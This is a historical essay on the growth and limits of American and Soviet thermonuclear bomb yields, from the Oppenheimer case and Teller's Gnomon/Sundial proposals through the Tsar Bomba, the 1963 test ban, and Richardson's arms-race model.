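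At the end of May all three members of the board found Oppenheimer loyal, but two, Gray and Morgan, recommended against restoring his clearance. They cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb as one reason, and complained that he had not supported the program enthusiastically once it was national policy. Evans dissented. On June 29, the day before Oppenheimer's consulting contract was due to expire, the AEC commissioners voted four to one against him. Strauss wrote the majority's opinion, which relied on defects in Oppenheimer's character and on his associations, and set aside his views on the bomb. Henry Smyth, who had advised against the Super in 1949, cast the only vote in his favor.

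Nearly five hundred people at Los Alamos signed a protest. When Teller visited the laboratory that summer, old colleagues refused to shake his hand. According to *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, the source notes for the historian Gregg Herken's book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Teller wrote to Strauss in early July that he had made "a grave mistake" in implying that a man's opinions could make him a security risk. Strauss and Robb talked him out of issuing a statement. In an undated letter from the same summer, he told the physicist Maria Mayer that he had felt like Daniel in the lions' den, that he had learned to tell the lions apart by their growls, and that "the worst of them is Rabi."

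It is hard to measure how far the Oppenheimer case silenced later dissent. The GAC discussed it with Strauss on July 15, and several members spoke of "very grave" damage to morale in the AEC's laboratories. Strauss thought it had helped at Los Alamos that the commissioners gave no weight to Oppenheimer's stand on the hydrogen bomb in their decision. But that stand had been in the charges, and two members of the board had held it against him, so any adviser could see that unwelcome advice might turn up years later in a security file. On the evening of July 14, the committee had refused the AEC general manager's request to let staff read its minutes, because members needed to be able to speak frankly. That was an old rule, and they might have kept it even without the case. It is also why the minutes record such blunt remarks about Teller.

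In December 2022 the secretary of energy, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the 1954 decision. She found that the AEC had used a flawed process that broke its own rules. She did not take a position in the order on whether Oppenheimer should have had a clearance, or on the hydrogen bomb.

### The meeting of July 1954

The GAC met at Albuquerque on July 12, 1954, and at Los Alamos on the next three days. Rabi was now its chairman, and only he and Oliver Buckley remained from the committee that had advised against the Super. The weapons laboratories gave briefings on the first three days. The audience included the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Pentagon dealt with the AEC, so people who could have asked for bigger bombs heard anything Teller said about them.

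Los Alamos had had a very successful spring, and Bradbury used it to argue for a change of direction. On the morning of July 14, he said that since 1947 American planners had not known what they wanted to do with weapons, but had wanted "to be able to do anything." He wanted the laboratories to settle on a few types that the armed forces needed in large numbers, and to make each as good as possible. Castle had led to four classes of hydrogen bomb, weighing from about 3,000 to 50,000 pounds, and he thought these covered strategic bombing. He said nobody was going to send a B-47 to deliver kilotons when a bomb of the same weight could yield 3 megatons. He thought the interesting work was now in small weapons for the battlefield and for air defense. His audience argued about the details, but according to the Atomic Energy Commission's minutes, nobody disagreed in principle.

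Teller spoke that afternoon. He began with Koon, which he called a great disappointment, and explained what his staff had learned from it. Almost all the rest of his talk is missing from the copies the government has released, and several pages in a row are blank. York then described Livermore's small fission weapons, including further work on the uranium compound that had failed twice in Nevada.

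In a less heavily censored copy, Wellerstein found that Teller had described the rest of his topic as "the possibility of much bigger bangs." He also found the names of the two devices, Gnomon and Sundial. Gnomon, at 1,000 megatons, was to serve as the primary for the 10,000-megaton Sundial. (A gnomon is the part of a sundial that casts the shadow.) The scheme added stages to the design that had made Mike work. Wellerstein reports that the designer Ted Taylor recalled understanding very early that stages could in theory be added without limit.

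If Sundial, the 10,000-megaton bomb, had matched the yield per pound of the first American hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry, it would have weighed something like 12,000 tons, about as much as a cruiser. A ship might have carried it, or its makers could have left it where they built it. A 1963 study suggested that 10,000 megatons, exploded 28 miles up, could start fires across an area the size of France.

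The committee gave its opinion in a closed session the next day. James Fisk, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, was ready to endorse Livermore's small weapons. But "Dr. Teller's 10,000 MT gadget" concerned him, and he wondered how much of the laboratory's effort was going into it. (Censors have removed the name he used in that question from the minutes.) Walter Whitman, a chemical engineer at MIT, said the thought of 10,000 megatons had shocked him because "it would contaminate the earth." Rabi called the talk about the device "an advertising stunt" and advised the others not to take it too seriously.

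Whitman could draw on an estimate from that morning, when Willard Libby, the chemist on the committee, reported on Project Sunshine, the AEC's secret study of worldwide fallout. Libby said that Castle had produced a very large amount of fallout over the continents, and he expected it to appear in food by Thanksgiving and in human bodies by Easter. He thought that contamination of the whole world might become dangerous between 2,000 and 20,000 megatons. The yield of a single Sundial would have been within that range. The comparison is rough, because long-lived fallout comes mainly from fission, and nobody outside the government knows how much of Sundial's yield would have come from fission. Libby was absent when the committee discussed Teller's proposal, and the released text does not show anyone comparing his estimate with Sundial's yield.

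The committee spent most of the session on Livermore's problems. Rabi and von Neumann called its analysis of the Koon failure remarkable and agreed that its staff were able. Von Neumann thought the laboratory had no real program of its own because it had defined its purpose as doing something riskier than Los Alamos. Rabi added that it was not responsible for any necessary part of the weapons program and badly needed a full-time director with real authority. He found even its plans for small weapons amateurish, because nobody at Livermore had studied how a war would be fought or what the planes and rockets would carry. The committee asked its weapons subcommittee to look into the laboratory and report.

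Nobody on the GAC appears to have asked what a 10,000-megaton bomb was for. In 1949 the committee had argued at length about targets, morality and setting an example. In 1954, with Oppenheimer gone, its members dismissed a device several hundred times as powerful as anything then tested, apparently within a few minutes. The exchange takes up less than half a page of the meeting record, and they may well have thought the idea deserved no more discussion.

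### How much is known about Gnomon and Sundial

Rabi was wrong to think that Livermore was only talking. In 2012 Wellerstein was inclined to give Rabi some credit, since Teller might have moved on if nobody encouraged him. In 2015 Wellerstein requested Livermore's Gnomon reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released a few, with nearly everything removed except the dates and serial numbers. The serial numbers showed that the laboratory had written at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955, eight months after the meeting. By 2021 he was writing flatly that Rabi had been mistaken.

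The evidence for the episode is uneven. The official minutes give the figure of 10,000 megatons twice on the same page. The names Gnomon and Sundial survive on only one copy, in the papers of Chuck Hansen, a private researcher who spent decades collecting declassified documents. Forty reports show that people at Livermore were paid to work on Gnomon, but a report can be two pages long, and without the texts nobody can say how many people worked on it or how far they got. There is no comparable set of reports for Sundial, which could not have worked without Gnomon.

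Wellerstein also writes that Livermore planned to test a prototype of Gnomon in 1956, during Operation Redwing, the next Pacific test series. He infers this from little evidence, mainly a Livermore memorandum of December 8, 1955, *Tsunami Problem*, which mentions a projected 60-megaton test. The memorandum's published abstract covers only Zuni, a much smaller Redwing shot, and concludes that it would not raise waves of any importance. Sixty megatons is far less than Gnomon's 1,000, though a designer could well have started with a reduced version. A history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) also mentions a 60-megaton test, but Wellerstein says in a footnote that he cannot tell whether it involved the same device. The test never took place, and the reason is not public.

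Less reliable evidence comes from an anonymous reader of Wellerstein's website, who cited Hansen's books in quoting an October 1954 memorandum by a member of the Joint Committee's staff. According to this extract, Livermore was working on Sundial and thought it might test Gnomon in 1956. Carson Mark of Los Alamos told the staff member that he saw no reason why staging should not reach yields of a thousand megatons or more, though his laboratory was not looking into it. If the extract is accurate, Teller's physics was not eccentric, but he was unusual in wanting to build such a bomb.

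In *The possibility of bigger bangs*, a companion piece to his history, Wellerstein (2021) describes how he compared copies of the same document in which different censors had removed different words, followed code names from one file to the next, and drew inferences from the text around the deletions. Even this careful work cannot recover an argument that every censor removed. If Teller gave the committee a military reason for Sundial on July 14, it is in the missing pages.

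### Teller's reasons

Teller himself would probably have said that he pressed for these bombs because he feared the Soviet Union. He had grown up in Hungary and had left Germany when Hitler came to power, and there is no reason to doubt that he dreaded Soviet rule. He had also believed since the war that holding back was useless. "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote to Fermi in October 1945, in a letter that Galison and Bernstein quote at the start of their article. In the same letter he argued that international control would be more stable if people first learned how dangerous the weapons could be. He held these views for the rest of his life, so he did not need a particular Soviet test to justify a new weapon.

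The Soviet threat does not explain why Gnomon and Sundial were meant to be so large. The largest Soviet explosion so far had been Joe-4, and American bombs already in production were many times more powerful. Nothing in the released part of the minutes connects the two devices with anything the Soviet Union had done or was expected to do. Fear of the Soviet Union had made politicians and generals willing to pay for a second laboratory, which made the proposal possible. But no one is known to have argued that 10,000 megatons would deter anything that 20 or 50 would not.

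The Air Force had some interest in larger bombs. On the evening of July 14, after a talk with SAC's head of operations research, von Neumann told the committee that the command had "great interest in large weapons." At another meeting he argued that SAC was confident of getting its big planes to their targets and wanted the largest possible bang, so the laboratories should make the heaviest class of bomb as powerful as they could. Libby agreed that it would be a mistake not to push for bigger weapons. Teller therefore had reason to expect a friendly hearing for bombs somewhat larger than Bravo. In his July 14 briefing, however, von Neumann also said that existing weapons could essentially do what SAC needed, and that its main task was now to destroy Soviet aircraft on the ground. SAC complained about its planes and fuzes, and preferred progress on a nuclear-powered bomber to progress on bombs.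 A bomb as heavy as a cruiser would not have met any of these needs.

Wellerstein connects the proposal with Livermore's troubles. The laboratory's hydrogen bomb had been a dud and its second Castle shot had been canceled, and Teller responded by proposing much larger bombs. The timing supports this. On the morning of the day Teller spoke, Bradbury, the head of Los Alamos, had told the same audience that the strategic field was more or less finished and that the future lay in small weapons of the kind his laboratory already knew how to make. If Bradbury was right, there was little reason to have a second laboratory devoted to hydrogen bombs. Very large yields were the one area in which Los Alamos was not competing. Rabi evidently saw the proposal this way too, since he called it an advertisement.

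Livermore's need for a program and a better reputation does not fully explain Teller's proposals. Livermore offered small weapons at the same meeting, and the committee preferred them, so Teller did not need Sundial to have a program. The laboratory's prospects also improved in March 1955, when two of its fission devices, Tesla and Turk, worked properly in Nevada. If Gnomon had been meant to rescue Livermore's reputation, its designers could have dropped it then. The memorandum about tsunamis suggests that they still had a 60-megaton test in mind that December, if Wellerstein is right to connect it with Gnomon.

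Teller's interest in very large bombs also long predates the laboratory. At Los Alamos during the war, he found the atomic bomb too much like engineering, and others, including Klaus Fuchs, had to take over much of his work on it. The physicist Robert Serber remembered that Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard in his office, with the yield and delivery method of each. The delivery method for the largest, at the end of the list, was "Backyard," because that bomb would probably have killed everyone on Earth and there was no point in moving it.

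That was a joke, but ten years later Teller described nearly the same weapon to a government committee. A scientist who had known him well told Wellerstein he did not doubt that Teller was serious about the 10,000-megaton bomb, "until the next enthusiasm took over." Wellerstein is inclined to think that ambition drove Teller more than any real belief that such a weapon would make the country safer, and the evidence does not support a much firmer conclusion. The two motives are also hard to separate because Teller had been right about the hydrogen bomb's prospects when most of his seniors were wrong. He had learned between 1949 and 1952 that a weapon distinguished committees called unnecessary could become the center of national strategy, so he had little reason to be impressed when another committee was shocked.

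Teller most likely proposed bombs of this size because he had long asked how large a bomb could be, and did so when he did because Livermore needed to offer something that Los Alamos did not. Soviet weapons help explain why the government paid him to study the question. A reader who gives more weight to the Soviet threat can fairly object that his reasons are in passages that censors deleted.

In September 1954 *Life* magazine reported that Teller had kept the idea of the hydrogen bomb "from dying of pure neglect," and a popular book by two journalists repeated the charge that Los Alamos and Oppenheimer had dragged their feet. The staff at Los Alamos, who had designed every American hydrogen bomb that worked, were outraged. That autumn Fermi, who was dying of cancer in Chicago, urged Teller to publish an article sharing the credit. "The Work of Many People" appeared in *Science* in February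 1955. By March, Livermore's Gnomon reports numbered 40.

In the summer of 1956, the Navy wanted a warhead for a submarine-launched missile, and this became Teller's next enthusiasm. He told a meeting of the Navy's advisers that within a few years Livermore could make one with a yield of about a megaton, far lighter than anything in existence. Los Alamos was more cautious, and Livermore got the job.

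## Why did yields stop rising?

In 1956 Livermore promised the Navy a warhead light enough for a missile that would fit on a submarine. Around the same time, the Air Force wanted a 60-megaton bomb. The Navy got its warhead, but the Air Force only came close to getting its bomb. The average yield of American weapons peaked in 1957, while the Air Force was still asking for much larger ones. In 1961 the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history over the Arctic.

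### How damage grows with yield

A nuclear blast spreads through a volume of air that grows in proportion to the energy released, so the distance at which it can wreck a given kind of building grows only as the cube root of the yield. Because a city is spread across the ground, the destroyed area grows as the square of that distance, which is the yield to the power of two-thirds. A bomb's weight rises roughly in proportion to its yield.

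By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb exploded at the best height does moderate damage out to 9.4 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. He concludes that the larger bomb is only a little more than twice as damaging. That is true of the distance, but the damaged area grows 4.6 times, from about 280 square miles to about 1,300. When a reader of his website pointed this out, Wellerstein answered that distance matters more for targeting, because it determines how far from its target a bomb can land and still destroy it.

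Eisenhower also measured damage by distance. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, Strauss defended very high yields at a briefing on the 1958 tests as a way to make up for aiming errors, and Eisenhower reminded him that a 40-megaton weapon would cause only about half again the damage of a 10-megaton one. Measured by area, the damage would be about two and a half times as great.

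Large bombs are a poor use of weight even when measured by the area they destroy. The table shows three ways to divide 100 megatons, with the area destroyed by a single 1-megaton bomb as one unit.

| Number of bombs | Yield of each | Area destroyed by each | Total area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 megatons | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 megatons | 4.64 | 46.4 |
| 100 | 1 megaton | 1 | 100 |

All three loads weigh roughly the same, but the hundred small bombs destroy almost five times the area that the single large one does.

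Accuracy matters even more when the target is small and strong, such as a missile silo. To destroy a silo, a bomb must explode within a certain distance of it, and that distance also grows as the cube root of yield. Halving a missile's miss distance therefore helps as much as multiplying its yield by eight. Bombers of the early 1950s could miss by miles, which gave Strauss's argument some force, but every improvement in guidance weakened it.

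The cube-root rule applies only to blast. Heat spreads over the surface of a growing sphere, so in perfectly clear air the area that receives a given amount of heat is proportional to yield. One 100-megaton bomb would therefore heat as large an area as a hundred 1-megaton bombs, though haze and the curve of the Earth would greatly reduce the larger bomb's reach. The amount of fallout depends on the total fission yield, however many bombs produce it. Small bombs spread over the countryside are also of little use against a single bunker deep inside a mountain, which was the kind of target the Air Force had in mind.

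### The 60-megaton bomb

General Thomas Power made a 60-megaton bomb the top priority of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in 1957. SAC wanted it for use against cities and buried command posts like the one the United States was building at Raven Rock, on the Pennsylvania border.

Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner who had long objected to large tests, appealed to Eisenhower against it. In March 1955 he had proposed a moratorium on weapons tests in *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission*, and Eisenhower had asked his staff to study the idea thoroughly. In a later letter Murray urged the president to act on his own initiative and stop testing multi-megaton weapons while "greatly accelerating tests of very small weapons." He did not oppose all nuclear weapons, only indiscriminate ones, and his objection was openly religious. In an article in *Life* in May 1957 he wrote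 that "an unlimited and indiscriminate use of force in warfare is unjust." He had worried that Strauss would persuade the magazine's publisher, Henry Luce, to drop the article, but Luce ran it and wrote to Strauss three weeks later to apologize.

Murray asked Eisenhower whether the country needed such a powerful bomb and whether it was consistent with moral law. Eisenhower had the Pentagon and the AEC study the matter. They concluded that developing the weapon was probably "not appropriate," largely because they expected bad publicity at home and abroad. They rejected Murray's moral argument, writing that the moral aspects of large weapons "do not differ from the use of any weapon having mass destruction ..." Oliver Buckley had told the General Advisory Committee much the same in 1949. Strauss (1957) recorded in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* that on August 9 Eisenhower approved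 the joint recommendation from Strauss and the secretaries of state and defense on what officials called the "Class A" weapon.

SAC kept asking for the bomb and expected a test during Operation Hardtack, the 1958 Pacific test series. Eisenhower ruled that out by setting a limit of 15 megatons. The limit probably applied to each explosion. Wellerstein describes it as a cap on the whole series, but Hardtack's Pacific tests added up to 35.6 megatons, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Livermore then assured SAC that it could have the bomb without a test. The laboratory offered a 25,000-pound version with a yield of 60 megatons and a 22,000-pound version with a yield of 45 megatons.

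Some officials hoped to eliminate fallout through bomb design. On June 24, 1957, Teller and Ernest Lawrence told Eisenhower that Livermore could make hydrogen bombs that got nearly all their energy from fusion. Two days later Eisenhower predicted in public that the country would have "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. Herbert York, the laboratory's director, had calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as an ordinary one, which made it useless for the missiles then under development. The armed forces mostly preferred lighter bombs to cleaner ones. Even a bomb with no fission would have made the soil, air and water around it radioactive.

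By then the armed forces were also specifying the weapons they wanted in much more detail. Norris Bradbury, the head of Los Alamos, complained in January 1958 that in 1952 the military "would not have dreamed" of telling his laboratory what size, weight or yield to aim for. Now, he wrote, Los Alamos risked becoming a factory that announced fantastic improvements every year, like a car maker, when "only the fenders have been changed." Missile warheads had to be designed to a weight limit. York had told the AEC in 1956 that two ideas from recent Nevada tests, one for the primary and one for the secondary, promised a small, light hydrogen bomb with double the yield per pound of existing ones. Designers could have used such advances to make big bombs bigger, but they mostly used them to put the same yield on smaller rockets.

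In August 1958 the Defense Department asked to test a more powerful missile warhead at Enewetak. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows that the Defense Department gave up the test easily. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said his department would not press the matter because the improvement was "not too high in priority or importance." Eisenhower did not think it was a good time for a large explosion in the Pacific, but he told the AEC to build the warhead and stockpile it untested.

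A few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Air Force's chief of staff asked the AEC to study weapons of 100 to 1,000 megatons. His staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but was not desirable. Its radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders, and testing one might be impractical. In April 1959 the Air Force Council put off taking a position. In March 1958 Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security assistant, had reported on a war game in which the players exploded 7,000 megatons in total, less than Teller's Sundial alone would have released. He told the National Security Council that life on the planet might be extinguished.

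The largest weapon the United States ever put into service, the Mark 41, dates from these years. It had a yield of about 25 megatons and apparently three stages, and it was never tested at full power. Its exact yield is still officially secret, although one document that the government may have released by mistake gives 23 megatons. A B-52 could carry two, and by the two-thirds rule the pair could already destroy about a quarter more area than a single 50-megaton bomb.

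### RDS-202 and the Tsar Bomba

Soviet designers had tried to build a very large bomb earlier than the Americans knew. Avraami Zavenyagin, the minister in charge, proposed scaling up the staged bomb of November 1955, and the project began in 1956 as RDS-202. One document gives its planned yield as 20 to 30 megatons. The bomb weighed 24 to 26 tons and was 26 feet long, almost too big for the machine shops. Workers welded the front part of the casing from 1,520 pieces. The bomb was ready to test that autumn.

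The bomb was never tested. Scientists were unsure what such a large bomb would do, and they could not predict the weather reliably enough to say how far the blast would reach or where the fallout would go, so officials postponed the test for more studies. Zavenyagin died on the last day of 1956, and the project had no comparable sponsor after him. The government put the bomb into storage in March 1957 and decided in 1958 to dismantle it, keeping only the casing.

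Both countries stopped testing at the end of 1958. In the summer of 1961 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to start again. He was in a confrontation with the West over Berlin, thought the new American president, John F. Kennedy, was weak, and had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States. He told the weapons scientists on July 10. Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Someone seems to have proposed a bomb of 100 megatons at the same meeting. Khrushchev was delighted and said it should hang over the capitalists "like a sword of Damocles."

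The designers had already been thinking about such a bomb, and some of them later traced the idea to the foreign press, which in May 1960 had speculated about bombs in the gigaton range (thousands of megatons). Victor Adamski, who worked on the project, recalled that Sakharov and others immediately tried to work out whether the reports were plausible, and in doing so arrived at the scheme they later used. They first planned a smaller experiment, but then came across the old casing of RDS-202, and its size apparently inspired them to build a full-sized bomb. These men were recalling events from decades earlier and had reputations to protect, and blaming the Western press may have been convenient. But Sakharov also wrote in his memoirs that he was considering the idea before anyone formally asked for it.

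The designers built the bomb in four months. Two younger physicists, Yuri Trutnev and Yuri Babaev, had found a more efficient way to transfer the primary's energy to the secondary, and Soviet crews had tested it in February 1958. It let the designers get more than twice the yield of RDS-202 from a bomb of the same size and weight. Sakharov was still changing the design days before the test because a colleague had concluded that it would not work, and Sakharov lacked the mathematical tools to prove otherwise. Leonid Feoktistov, of the rival laboratory, later looked at the design and was disappointed to find only an increase in weight and size.

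Sakharov also halved the yield, from 100 megatons to 50, by replacing the uranium around the fusion fuel with lead. The 100-megaton version would have added about half as much fission debris as all the tests before the moratorium. He had calculated in 1958 that even a clean explosion would cause about 6,600 premature deaths per megaton over the following 8,000 years, through radioactive carbon in the air. By that estimate, the 50-megaton version would still cause 330,000 deaths. He wrote that he wanted "an absolute record" in the hope that nobody would ask for another series of atmospheric tests.

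On October 17 Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress that the full 100 megatons might "break our own windows." The United Nations General Assembly appealed to him not to test the smaller version either. A bomber dropped it over Novaya Zemlya on October 30, with a parachute to give the crew time to get away. The fireball was nearly six miles across and the cloud rose 42 miles. The bomb weighed 60,000 pounds and hung below the plane, because it did not fit inside. (The name Tsar Bomba came only in the 1990s.)

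American analysts thought the yield was higher than 50 megatons, and the CIA guessed that it might have been 63. According to Wellerstein, the American weapons scientist Sig Hecker told Trutnev many years later that the American estimate had been 57, and Trutnev replied, "Sig, it doesn't matter." Trutnev was right about blast damage, which by the cube-root rule extends only 8 percent farther at 63 megatons than at 50.

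### Second thoughts in Washington

The White House called the explosion a political act. It said that day that there was "no mystery about producing a 50-megaton bomb" and that the government had decided several years earlier that such weapons offered no essential military capability.

The US government had already begun reconsidering very large bombs. Shortly after Khrushchev first mentioned 100 megatons, General Austin Betts of the AEC asked both weapons laboratories what an American version would take. On October 18, twelve days before the Soviet test, AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told Kennedy that a 100-megaton bomb would weigh about 30,000 pounds. He said the country could have one in six months to a year, but only by neglecting other work, and that a test at no more than 10 megatons would be enough to make it reliable. Livermore scientists recommended that the government reconsider weapons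 of 50 to 1,000 megatons "for their possible military use."

The United States was looking for a use for such bombs as much as for the bombs themselves. In an early 1962 report that Wellerstein quotes, a scientist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, told colleagues that the Soviet test had led people to suspect that such bombs had a good use that had so far "escaped our attention." He added that the military would feel good with a few in the stockpile, even though no known targets justified them.

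The United States tested nothing close to the size of the Tsar Bomba that year. The more than thirty explosions of Operation Dominic, in the Pacific, totaled about 40 megatons, less than the Tsar Bomba alone. Three of them tested a new Livermore design called RIPPLE, which promised very high fusion yields at low weight, though a large version would probably have been too wide for a bomber. In December 1962 Seaborg told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the AEC could build a very high-yield weapon if ordered, but that the work would be "much larger than any previous AEC weaponization effort."

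### The choice of 1963

McNamara asked for the bomb in March 1963, and the Joint Chiefs agreed. His deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, told Seaborg that the department wanted the highest yield a B-52 could carry "without requiring further nuclear tests." Seaborg answered in April that the easiest course was to enlarge the Mark 41. The enlarged bomb would weigh 35,000 pounds, yield 50 or perhaps as much as 65 megatons, and just about fit in the plane. The first would be ready in 1966 at the earliest. Los Alamos and Livermore had earlier spoken of 30,000 pounds or less, but a design that nobody could test had to be conservative. Seaborg also said that the president would have to decide.

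Kennedy's negotiators were by then working toward a treaty with Moscow to end tests in the atmosphere. William Foster, who had pressed for a bigger hydrogen bomb program at the Pentagon in 1952, now ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In May he heard about the studies and warned Seaborg that news of them would damage the American negotiating position and appear to contradict presidents' public statements.

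The treaty would particularly affect high-yield weapons because it would allow only underground tests. An underground test has to keep the whole fireball below the surface, or radioactive gas escapes. The fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles, and the deepest mine in the world is two and a half miles deep. The AEC advised the White House and Congress that it could keep improving most kinds of weapons through underground tests, but would learn little about very high yields. The Soviet Union was ahead only in very high yields, and the treaty would preserve that lead.

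Curtis LeMay, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Kennedy that he wanted a 100-megaton bomb. He would accept the Atomic Energy Commission's assurance that it could develop a 50-megaton bomb without testing, and he understood that rejecting the Limited Test Ban Treaty would hurt the country politically. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in August 1963.

In August 1963, McNamara defended the test ban treaty before the Senate. He conceded that the Soviets led in very high yields but said the United States had "no great interest" in them, since several smaller weapons could do more damage than one large one. He had formally asked for a very high-yield bomb in March. The arithmetic was the same then, so it cannot be what changed his mind. By August he needed the Senate to approve the treaty, and a large Soviet lead in useful weapons would have been an argument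 against it. He had also changed his mind less than he let senators think. In April 1964 his deputy, Cyrus Vance, told President Johnson that very high-yield weapons were "significantly superior" against very hard targets such as deep bunkers.

The AEC kept preparing to test a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons. Under a program called Readiness, it committed to being able to do so within 90 days if Moscow broke the treaty. Sandia built two dummy bombs that could take a warhead at short notice. One was the largest shape that a B-52 could hold, and the other hung half out of the plane with the bomb bay doors removed, as the Tsar Bomba had. In June 1964 McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, asked whether anyone really needed this. Someone wrote on his memorandum, "My guess is we could go slower on this."

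The military case for larger bombs was also weakening. The Joint Chiefs had justified drop tests of the larger dummy by saying the stockpile needed such a bomb. Seaborg's journal for early 1964 records that an official named Howard found their reasons unpersuasive and rewrote their letter, justifying the tests instead as preparation for measuring what such a bomb would do to the United States. Crews practiced with the dummies for years. Around 1968 someone at Sandia suggested filling one type with gasoline and dropping it on Vietnam. In 1976 Sandia gave NASA the special trailer used to move that type, and NASA used it to load parachute test vehicles for the Space Shuttle.

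### Which cause mattered most

The average yield and the record yield need different explanations. The average was already falling before the treaty, as smaller weapons for missiles and the battlefield filled the stockpile. The arithmetic of blast damage and the weight limits of missiles explain most of that change. Destroying much of the Soviet population did not require 50-megaton weapons. In a 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that American alert forces carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population.

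Problems with testing or public reaction blocked nearly all the American proposals for giant bombs. The 1957 report cited the risk of bad publicity. Eisenhower's limit kept the bomb out of the 1958 test series, and in 1959 the Air Force hesitated over fallout and the difficulty of a test. In 1963 the obstacle was a treaty that owed much to public anger about fallout, which had been building since Bravo. The two-thirds rule alone did not stop the proposals. Lee DuBridge had used it against the Super in 1949, and officials knew it well when SAC asked for 60 megatons and when McNamara asked for the biggest bomb a B-52 could lift.

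Still, the treaty did not forbid a 50-megaton bomb. Livermore had offered in 1958 to build one without testing it, Gilpatric had asked for one on those terms, and LeMay was ready to accept it, but the government did not go ahead after 1963. The likeliest reason is that the bomb had no military use important enough to justify the expense and the embarrassment. SAC would have liked one, but it already had the Mark 41, and the Pentagon gave up its large missile test in 1958 after a few minutes' conversation. The bombs' low military value made them easy to refuse, and fallout gave presidents a reason to. The treaty then kept the question from being reopened until the people who cared about it had moved on.

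Wellerstein puts more weight on embarrassment. He thinks that neither country shied away from megatonnage itself, but that very large bombs were harder to use and came to symbolize the absurdity of the arms race in a way that thousands of smaller ones did not. The stockpile supports his first point, since it passed 20,000 megatons in 1960 without a single bomb above 25 megatons. Murray (1959), in *Report of Thomas E. Murray to the Chairman of the Joint Committee*, had proposed that the two countries dismantle their megaton weapons, not only the largest ones, on a matching basis. That would have removed most of the destructive power on both sides, and neither government took it up.

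The Soviet side is less well documented. The CIA eventually concluded that Moscow would not deploy 100-megaton bombs in large numbers or put them on missiles. Sakharov had hoped the Tsar Bomba would end Soviet testing in the atmosphere, but high-yield tests continued for another year, which he later blamed for his final break with the weapons program. Some of the bomb's designers have claimed that it led to the treaty. It helped make fallout a public issue again, but it also led McNamara's department to ask for a bomb of its own, a request that nearly became an obstacle to the treaty.

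### High-yield weapons now

The largest bomb in the American arsenal is the B83, at 1.2 megatons, about a twentieth of the Mark 41's yield. In 2022 the Biden administration planned to retire it. The United States began producing a newer bomb, the B61-13, in 2025 for use against hardened and spread-out targets. It yields about 360 kilotons and relies on a guided tail kit for accuracy. Outside analysts estimate that China's DF-5, an old silo-based missile, carries a warhead of several megatons. In 2021 Wellerstein put the combined yield of the American stockpile at around 2,000 megatons, a tenth of its 1960 peak.

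Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean, is the one current weapon that people mention alongside the Tsar Bomba. Sakharov proposed something similar after the 1961 test. Some early press reports gave Poseidon a warhead of up to 100 megatons, but in 2018 a Russian defense industry source told the news agency TASS that it would carry up to two megatons. Moscow has not published a figure. Unlike the Tsar Bomba, a very large charge exploded at sea level would suck up water and debris and could spread dangerous fallout over hundreds of thousands of square miles. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had run a Poseidon on its nuclear power unit for the first time.

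The next day President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing its nuclear weapons. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that these tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and Putin told his officials to draft proposals on preparing for Russian tests. The 1963 treaty still restricts both countries to underground nuclear explosions, and nobody can test a 50-megaton bomb at full power underground.

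## Did fear of the Soviet Union drive the escalation?

Americans who wanted bigger bombs usually gave the Soviet Union as their reason. Strauss did so in 1949, Foster in 1952 and the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1953. Judging from their letters, they seem to have meant it. But they were also asking for money, and a laboratory director who only wanted to see how large an explosion he could make would have given the same reason. The order of events and what each official knew when he asked for a weapon are better evidence of motive.

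The simplest theory that makes fear the main cause is action-reaction, in which each side builds in response to what the other has built or is expected to build. If the theory is right, a step by one side should usually follow a step by the other and be roughly proportional to it.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered the forecasting of weather by calculation, put action-reaction into equations in the 1930s. He died in September 1953, seven weeks after Joe-4, and his book on the subject came out in 1960. If x stands for one country's arms and y for the other's, his model is:

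dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The constants a and b measure fatigue, which is how much the cost of a country's own arms slows their further growth. Richardson called g and h grievances, meaning hostility or ambition that would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms.

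Arms settle at a fixed level if fatigue outweighs reaction (ab is larger than kl). If reaction outweighs fatigue and the countries have any grievance, arms grow faster and faster without limit.

For simplicity, suppose two identical countries both have a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 1, and start with no arms. Their arms, x, are then always equal, so each country's arms grow at the rate kx − x + 1. Growth stops when that rate reaches zero, at x = 1/(1 − k).

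| Reaction (k) | Arms after 2 units of time | Arms after 10 units | Final level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 17.2 | None |

Raising the reaction from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the final level five times as high, and above 1 the race never levels off. Early on, a race that will level off at 10 looks much like one that never will. In the top row, two countries that ignore each other both still arm, so an observer who saw only the totals might think they were racing.

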